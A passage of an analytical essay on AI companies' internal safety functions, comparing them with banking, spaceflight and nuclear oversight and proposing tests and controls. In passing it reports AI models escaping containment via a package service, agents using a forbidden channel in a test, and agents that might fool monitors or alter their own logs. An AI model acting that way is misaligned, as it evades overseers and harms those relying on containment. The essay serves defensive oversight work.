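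In November, OpenAI also began to require a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. These reviews close part of the gap that the Hugging Face incident exposed, but the prototype in that incident was still in research and would not yet have reached the first review. For models at that stage, safety depends on the safety case for training and the containment around them. No refusal from the new reviews is publicly known yet, so it is too early to judge them.

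### Doubts among employees

On November 24, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies reportedly had internal models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

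OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. Anthropic is right about internal models, since the Hugging Face incident involved one that was never meant for the public. But neither company explained in its reply what its safety bodies had done with these doubts.

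"Many employees" could mean thirty people or a thousand, and those who talk to reporters are probably more worried than most. The Axios report is still a reason to check the internal record. The system may be working despite the unhappiness if the Safety Advisory Group or the Responsible Scaling Officer has received the same concerns in writing and answered them, but it isn't working if they first learned of the concerns from Axios.

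### Six tests

The table applies six tests from banking, spaceflight and nuclear power. "Documented" means that public evidence shows the company has the arrangement, "partly documented" means that the evidence shows only part of the arrangement, and "unknown" means that the evidence is inconclusive. A mark of "documented" doesn't prove that the arrangement works.

| Test | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
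|---|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof on those who want to proceed | Partly documented: safety cases for training and a pause rule for alerts, but no published standard of proof | Partly documented: published risk reports argue that risks are acceptable, but the company dropped its promise to pause | Partly documented: safety cases at critical capability levels |
| Place outside the line | Partly documented: a board committee outside management, but executives appoint the advisory group | Partly documented: an independent trust, but the safety officer has also been chief science officer | Partly documented: separate councils, led by company executives |
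| Rank and access | Partly documented: the head of safety explained the shelving of a model, but the reporting line above that post is unclear | Documented: a co-founder holds the post and decides with the chief executive | Partly documented: senior executives lead the councils, but their access to Alphabet's board is unclear |
| Written mandate with escalation | Partly documented: written duties and board review, but escalation failed in June and OpenAI is revising the rules | Partly documented: written duties and a route for reporting breaches of the policy | Unknown: named councils, but no clear public route for an objection |
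| Protection | Partly documented: a policy on raising concerns and SB 53, but a dispute over three dismissals | Partly documented: anonymous reporting and SB 53 | Partly documented: SB 53 covers safety staff in California, but many staff work in London |
| Outside link | Documented: embedded assessors who can reach a board committee | Documented: METR's eleven weeks inside the company and its published disagreements | Partly documented: outside groups tested Gemini 3 before its release |

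OpenAI's column has more detail partly because the company had more public trouble. An incident forces a company to publish timelines and new rules, so there is less to examine at a company that had fewer incidents or disclosed less. For this reason, the table is not a ranking.

The "documented" marks are also easier to earn than they look. Anthropic gets one for rank because its officer is a co-founder, but the same fact counts against it in the row above. A senior insider is probably better in an emergency, and an independent officer is probably better for slow, routine drift. A company could have both advantages by giving the senior officer a deputy who has no research duties and can write to the board directly.

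### What an insider could check in a week

Public documents leave out most of the arguments safety staff lost. Suppose one company's safety group objects to ten plans in a year and wins three times, while another's objects to three plans and wins every time. Outsiders would see three delayed models at each company but not the seven overruled objections, which may be the most important fact about the first company.

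The documents also can't show when the safety staff heard about a plan, or what a report contained before executives edited it. A company could publish an excellent framework and still give the safety group the test results only on the evening before the launch.

An employee can find out much of this in a few days. Under OpenAI's framework, any employee is entitled to request a summary of a model's test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with exceptions for very sensitive information. An employee could request the summaries for the last five major releases and compare them with what the company did. They could also record how long the request takes and whether anyone asks why they want to know.

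A member of the safety staff could also find out, for each of those releases, when the safety group received the final model, when it gave its recommendation and when the marketing team set the launch day. If marketing regularly set the launch day before the group gave its recommendation, the group was probably reviewing decisions the company had already made. The staff member should also look for a recommendation that went against the company's commercial interests and find out what happened to it.

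The power to stop a training run is easy to test. The insider can ask three people on the overnight shift who may halt a run at 2 a.m. and who must approve restarting it. If they give three different answers, the company has not fixed the problem of June 27. A drill would be a better test. With the security team's permission, someone could send a harmless fake alert and time how long it takes for the run to pause and for the head of safety to hear about it.

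Insiders can make other checks by asking questions. Those that help at a bank, about pay, private meetings with directors and the treatment of past objectors, are just as useful at an AI company. At Google DeepMind, an insider could ask the leaders of the councils which of them can refuse a response plan. At Anthropic, an insider could ask what the Responsible Scaling Officer would do if the research side wanted a model that the officer thought too dangerous, and whether that has ever happened.

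## Allowing for the ways AI development differs

The six tests come from industries that lend money or run fairly familiar machines. Some differences between those industries and AI development weaken the comparison, but most affect how a safety function should work rather than whether a company needs one.

### No accepted measure of risk

A bank can state its risk in dollars, and a nuclear operator can state the yearly chance of damage to a reactor's core. An AI company has no comparable figure for the chance that a model escapes or helps someone build a weapon. Drawing on long experience with critical systems such as flight controls, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that AI evaluation lacks the theories needed to turn test results into quantified confidence.

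| Industry | Example of a limit | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | $2.3 billion (Lehman, fiscal 2006) | The amount the bank could lose in a year and still make an acceptable profit |
| Spaceflight | 1 in 270 per mission (NASA's commercial crew capsules) | The chance that an astronaut dies or is permanently disabled |
| Nuclear power | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | The chance of severe damage to the core |

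A fleet of 100 reactors that barely met the nuclear limit would have about one core damage accident a century. To be 95 percent confident that an AI model fails less than once in 10,000 uses, a company would need about 30,000 trials without a failure. It could run that many quickly, but the trials would also have to resemble real use, which is much harder to arrange.

The older industries' risk estimates are less reliable than they look, though. GAO's *NASA Commercial Crew Program* (2018), a report by Congress's auditors, found that NASA officials calculated the risk to crews in several ways, so the risk NASA was accepting depended on who presented the result. NASA settled its approach for Boeing's Starliner in August 2019 and documented that the capsule met the limit on crew risk. Less than five years later, five thrusters failed on the capsule's first flight with a crew. The NRC has advised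 caution about estimates of core damage below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year because uncertainties remain in the analysis. An analyst at Davis-Besse could not have included the hole in the reactor lid in an estimate before anyone knew it was there.

American nuclear plants also had to keep quality assurance staff independent before anyone could quantify reactor risk. That requirement has applied since 1970, and according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, no method for quantifying the risk existed until 1975. The agency left the 1-in-10,000 figure out of its final policy in 1986 and only later used it as a subsidiary goal. Its advisory committee had argued in 1979 that such figures would be useful yardsticks even where engineers had to rely mainly on judgment.

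An AI company can set a safety limit without knowing the probability of harm. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, describes how nuclear sites handle terrorism, a risk that is also hard to quantify. The authorities specify a "design basis threat", which is the number and abilities of the attackers a site must be able to defeat. An AI company could similarly require its containment to survive three weeks of attack by two outside experts who have all the documentation. Its safety staff could enforce that rule, and if the containment failed, managers would find it hard to argue that it had nearly passed.

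### Safety researchers who judge their own work

Bank risk officers don't usually design the loans they review, but at an AI company the people best able to judge a safeguard are often the ones who built it. AI companies' safety frameworks also rely heavily on adjusting the model itself, which Bloomfield and Rushby compare to "the fox guarding the henhouse".

NASA had a similar problem in its commercial crew program, where one safety official both worked in the program and held independent technical authority over it. The GAO recommended splitting the roles, and in 2018 NASA gave them to two people. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends the same separation for a hypothetical US government project to build human-level AI, with one team managing the risks and another estimating them.

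A company with few experts can separate them by project instead of by profession. A researcher who built the monitor for one model could review the containment of another, and explain the monitor's weaknesses to its reviewer. This doesn't help if everyone trusts the same flawed method. The quality assurance staff at Davis-Besse accepted the acid on the reactor's lid for that reason.

Simple safeguards reduce the problem because more people can check them. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that operators can keep a reactor within safe limits by measuring a few quantities, such as temperature, pressure and flow, without tracking everything in the core. Similarly, an auditor who knows little about neural networks can test a rule that stops any training job that reaches the internet. However, no such rule can detect whether a model is giving subtly bad advice, so the company still needs experts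 for that.

### Models that change within weeks

A three-month review is a small part of a reactor's life, which lasts decades, but an AI model may be obsolete before such a review ends. If the safety staff are always assessing a model that has already been replaced, managers will learn to go ahead without them.

Reviewers can reuse most of an earlier review, however. Suppose a safety case makes 40 claims about a model, and a new version affects six of them. The reviewers can check those six and any claims that depend on them, and keep the rest. Bloomfield and Rushby worked on a US military research project to automate parts of this process and think more automation is feasible, although some of the tools are immature.

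Twenty small changes can add up to a very different model without anyone reviewing the whole, so a company also needs triggers for a full review. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests combining a regular schedule with two other triggers: a set increase in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power, and the appearance of a listed dangerous ability. At one time, OpenAI's framework called for new tests at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. Over a 64-fold increase, OpenAI's rule would lead to six rounds of tests, Anthropic's to three and Google DeepMind's to two.

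Stopping an activity can be much faster than reviewing it. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, note that even the lowest-ranking sailor on an American aircraft carrier can abort a landing. Junior staff can stop a landing but not authorize one, and an unnecessary abort does little harm because the pilot can fly around and try again. An AI company could let anyone on duty pause a training run on the same terms, provided its engineers can save the model's state and resume later.

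An AI lab should reserve its slower reviews for decisions it can't reverse. If it gives staff access to a model and finds a fault, it can usually withdraw the access. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, it can't recover all the copies. Some slow reviews are worth the delay, and models change within weeks partly because managers chose that schedule.

### Harm to outsiders, and competitors who go ahead

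A company has less reason to listen to its safety staff when other people would bear most of the harm. Suppose a release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, and the company could pay at most $100 billion before going bankrupt. A delay would remove the danger but cost $300 million. The company's expected loss from the release is $100 million, so a manager who thinks only of the company's money would go ahead. The expected damage to everyone is $1 billion, so the delay is worth it.

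Banks and reactors also endanger outsiders, but their owners usually lose heavily in the same accident. The nuclear industry deals with part of this problem by defining safety in terms of risk to the public. Under the NRC's 1986 goals, a plant should add no more than 0.1 percent to the average neighbor's risk of prompt death from accidents. If other accidents kill 5 in 10,000 people a year, the plant may add 5 in 10 million. An AI company's safety mandate can likewise require staff to count harm to outsiders in full. But a mandate doesn't change who bears the losses, which is a good reason to also have regulation and legal liability. No internal function can replace them.

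Competition is a harder problem. Anthropic's point that less careful companies may keep developing AI can be a good argument against a long, unilateral pause, but not against most of what safety staff ask for. For example, OpenAI's staff found agents using a forbidden channel during a test in June 2026, and stopping that test for a few days would hardly have helped a competitor.

Managers can also cite competition as a reason to proceed every time, since there is always a competitor. The safety staff should therefore require those who want to proceed to provide evidence of which company is about to release what, when, and with which safeguards.

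### Work that no human has read

AI agents now write much of the code and run many of the experiments at AI companies, so a human reviewer may see a tidy summary of work that no person did or checked.

Suppose 1,000 agents each take 200 actions a day, and ten of those 200,000 actions are dangerous. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each action can read 960 in an eight-hour day. If the reviewer picks actions at random, they have about a 5 percent chance of seeing at least one of the dangerous ones. Twenty reviewers would have about a 64 percent chance.

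Bank risk officers can't read every trade, so they rely on limits. Safety staff at an AI company can't read everything its agents do either, but they can use other models to choose what people should read. A monitor built from a similar model may have the same blind spots as the agents, or the agents may persuade it that their work is harmless. The safety staff should therefore regularly plant harmful actions among the agents' real ones and count how many the monitor flags. A monitor that misses ten of 50 planted actions is plainly inadequate, and even one that flags all 50 may miss kinds of harmful action that its testers didn't think of.

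Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that oversight requirements should grow as AI speeds up the research, and that a board should set firm limits on what the systems may do. A sensible first limit would bar agents from changing their own permissions, logs or monitors.

This seems the most serious of the five differences. The others make a safety function's work harder, but this one can deprive it of the information that all its other powers depend on. If a company can't reconstruct what its agents did, it should give them less to do, even though that would slow its research.

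### What favors AI companies

Skilled AI researchers are scarce, which gives them bargaining power that Boisjoly and McDonald lacked. A booster engineer in Utah had few other potential employers, whereas an AI safety researcher can often move to a competitor or an outside evaluator. OpenAI gave up its non-criticism agreements after the Kokotajlo affair, probably in part because the publicity could have made it harder to hire people.

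This power has limits, as OpenAI's three dismissals in the fall of 2026 showed. Mostly well-known researchers have it, and they can threaten to leave only while they still work there. If they do leave, the company has one fewer objector. Their power may also shrink as AI agents take over more of the research, so staff who want better protections should negotiate them soon.

The leaders of AI companies also say publicly that their technology could be extremely dangerous. NASA's managers, by contrast, had declared the shuttle operational. An employee at Anthropic who warns of a catastrophe can quote Amodei's own call for legislation.

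Such statements are useful but easy to make. Before the Columbia accident, NASA's managers said that safety came first. According to Dulac and colleagues, they also gave shuttle staff a screensaver that counted down to a milestone in building the space station. Staff at an AI company can learn more about its priorities from the deadlines their managers mention every day than from an essay about risk.

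### Reliable organizations and normal accidents

All of this assumes that the way a company organizes its safety work makes a difference. Sociologists have argued about that since the 1980s.

High-reliability theory, the optimistic side, began in the mid-1980s at the University of California, Berkeley, as Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*. The researchers studied organizations that did dangerous work with few disasters, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the features they thought explained this record, including leaders who put safety first, several independent channels for decisions, authority for the people closest to a danger, and constant learning from near misses.

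The theory has a weak foundation. Bourrier (2011) notes that the researchers decided at the start which organizations counted as highly reliable. Unless they also studied unreliable ones, they couldn't know whether those had the same features. Dulac and colleagues add that the technology was stable and that, by the researchers' own account, the staff knew almost everything technical about it. The researchers also observed the carriers in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flights in bad weather with little consequence. An AI company understands its models poorly, changes them constantly and loses money when it waits.

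After the accident at Three Mile Island, Charles Perrow developed the opposing theory, set out in *Normal Accidents* (1984), that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. Such systems combine interactive complexity, in which parts affect one another in ways nobody planned, with tight coupling, in which trouble spreads before anyone can understand it. Safety devices can make this worse by adding parts. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed for extra safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

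The Hugging Face incident fits Perrow's description quite well, because a service that supplied software packages became a way out without any single part having to break.

Perrow concluded that people should not build the most dangerous systems of this kind. Dulac and colleagues consider this too pessimistic, because engineers can make a system simpler or separate its parts. Air traffic controllers, for example, divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. AI labs can take the same sort of measure by cutting training off from the internet. Safety staff can therefore best use Perrow's theory to argue for simpler systems before they ask for more committees.

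### Whether extra layers make people careless

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons. *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* reproduces a passage from his 1993 book in which he concluded that the military had done worse than people knew but better than they should have expected. He blamed the problems on "the inherent limits of organizational safety", not on incompetence.

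Sagan later argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards to nuclear sites could make them less secure. One fault may defeat several guards, as when a new guard is secretly working for the attackers. Guards may also try less hard because they expect a colleague to act. And managers who feel better protected may take more risks, as Thiokol's executives did when they relied on the second O-ring. An AI lab's safety group, audit team and outside assessor could fail in the same three ways.

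Bunn accepted that this could happen but showed that the result depends heavily on the numbers assumed. In Sagan's example, a lone guard is 75 percent effective, and each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn thought it more plausible that each extra guard would multiply everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, or perhaps 0.95. If each of *n* guards independently has a chance *e* of stopping an attack, the chance that at least one stops it is 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

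| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

A second guard helps in all three versions, and six guards are useless only under Sagan's assumption. Bunn also suggested that having more guards can give each of them courage, since guards who feel hopelessly outnumbered may run away. A safety officer who has to object alone is probably also more likely to back down.

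Neither Sagan nor Bunn had data on the real size of the effect. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms with a computer simulation, but a simulation can only show what follows from its assumptions. Sagan said in CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017) that the exchange had made him and Bunn realize how little good empirical work there was on insider threats. The bank studies slightly support Sagan, because banks with a chief risk officer used more of the riskiest derivatives.

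### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Hospitals have tried to copy high-reliability organizations, and there are enough hospitals to compare results. *High reliability organizations and healthcare safety outcomes on patients and staff* (Morales, Hilton and colleagues, 2026) found 11 relevant studies. In one, serious safety events at 32 children's hospitals fell by 32 percent over three years, but the study only compared the hospitals with their own earlier results. Another compared 18 US veterans' facilities that adopted a high-reliability program with 121 that had not. Staff at the 18 reported more problems, and several measures of safety culture improved more there, but serious events did not differ significantly between the two groups.

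Randall, Slovensky and colleagues (2021), in *The Relationship between High-reliability practice and Hospital-acquired conditions*, found no link between a hospital's overall high-reliability score and serious harm at 25 children's hospitals. Hospitals with a better safety culture did have less harm, but the sample is small, and staff may feel safer because their hospital has few accidents. Overall, the hospital evidence gives high-reliability theory modest support at best.

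If high-reliability theory is right, AI training runs whose staff report problems early and can stop work should have fewer serious incidents than other equally complex runs. If Perrow is right, incidents should depend mainly on how complex and tightly coupled the runs are, and better safety practices should make little difference until engineers simplify them. Investigators could test this by comparing many runs at several companies. They should count incidents, such as an agent reaching a forbidden network, from automatic logs rather than staff reports, because a company with a good culture will report more of its own mistakes and could look worse than a secretive one.

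Sagan's claim is easier to test, since a company could do it in a month. It could plant flaws in practice safety cases and tell a random half of the reviewers that another team will check the cases after them. Suppose reviewers who think they are the last check find 70 percent of the flaws. If two teams' misses are independent, teams that each find 45 percent will together find about 70 percent, so a second team is worth having as long as each team finds more than about 45 percent. If the teams miss the same flaws, that threshold is higher, and the company would do better to replace the second team with one that uses a different method.
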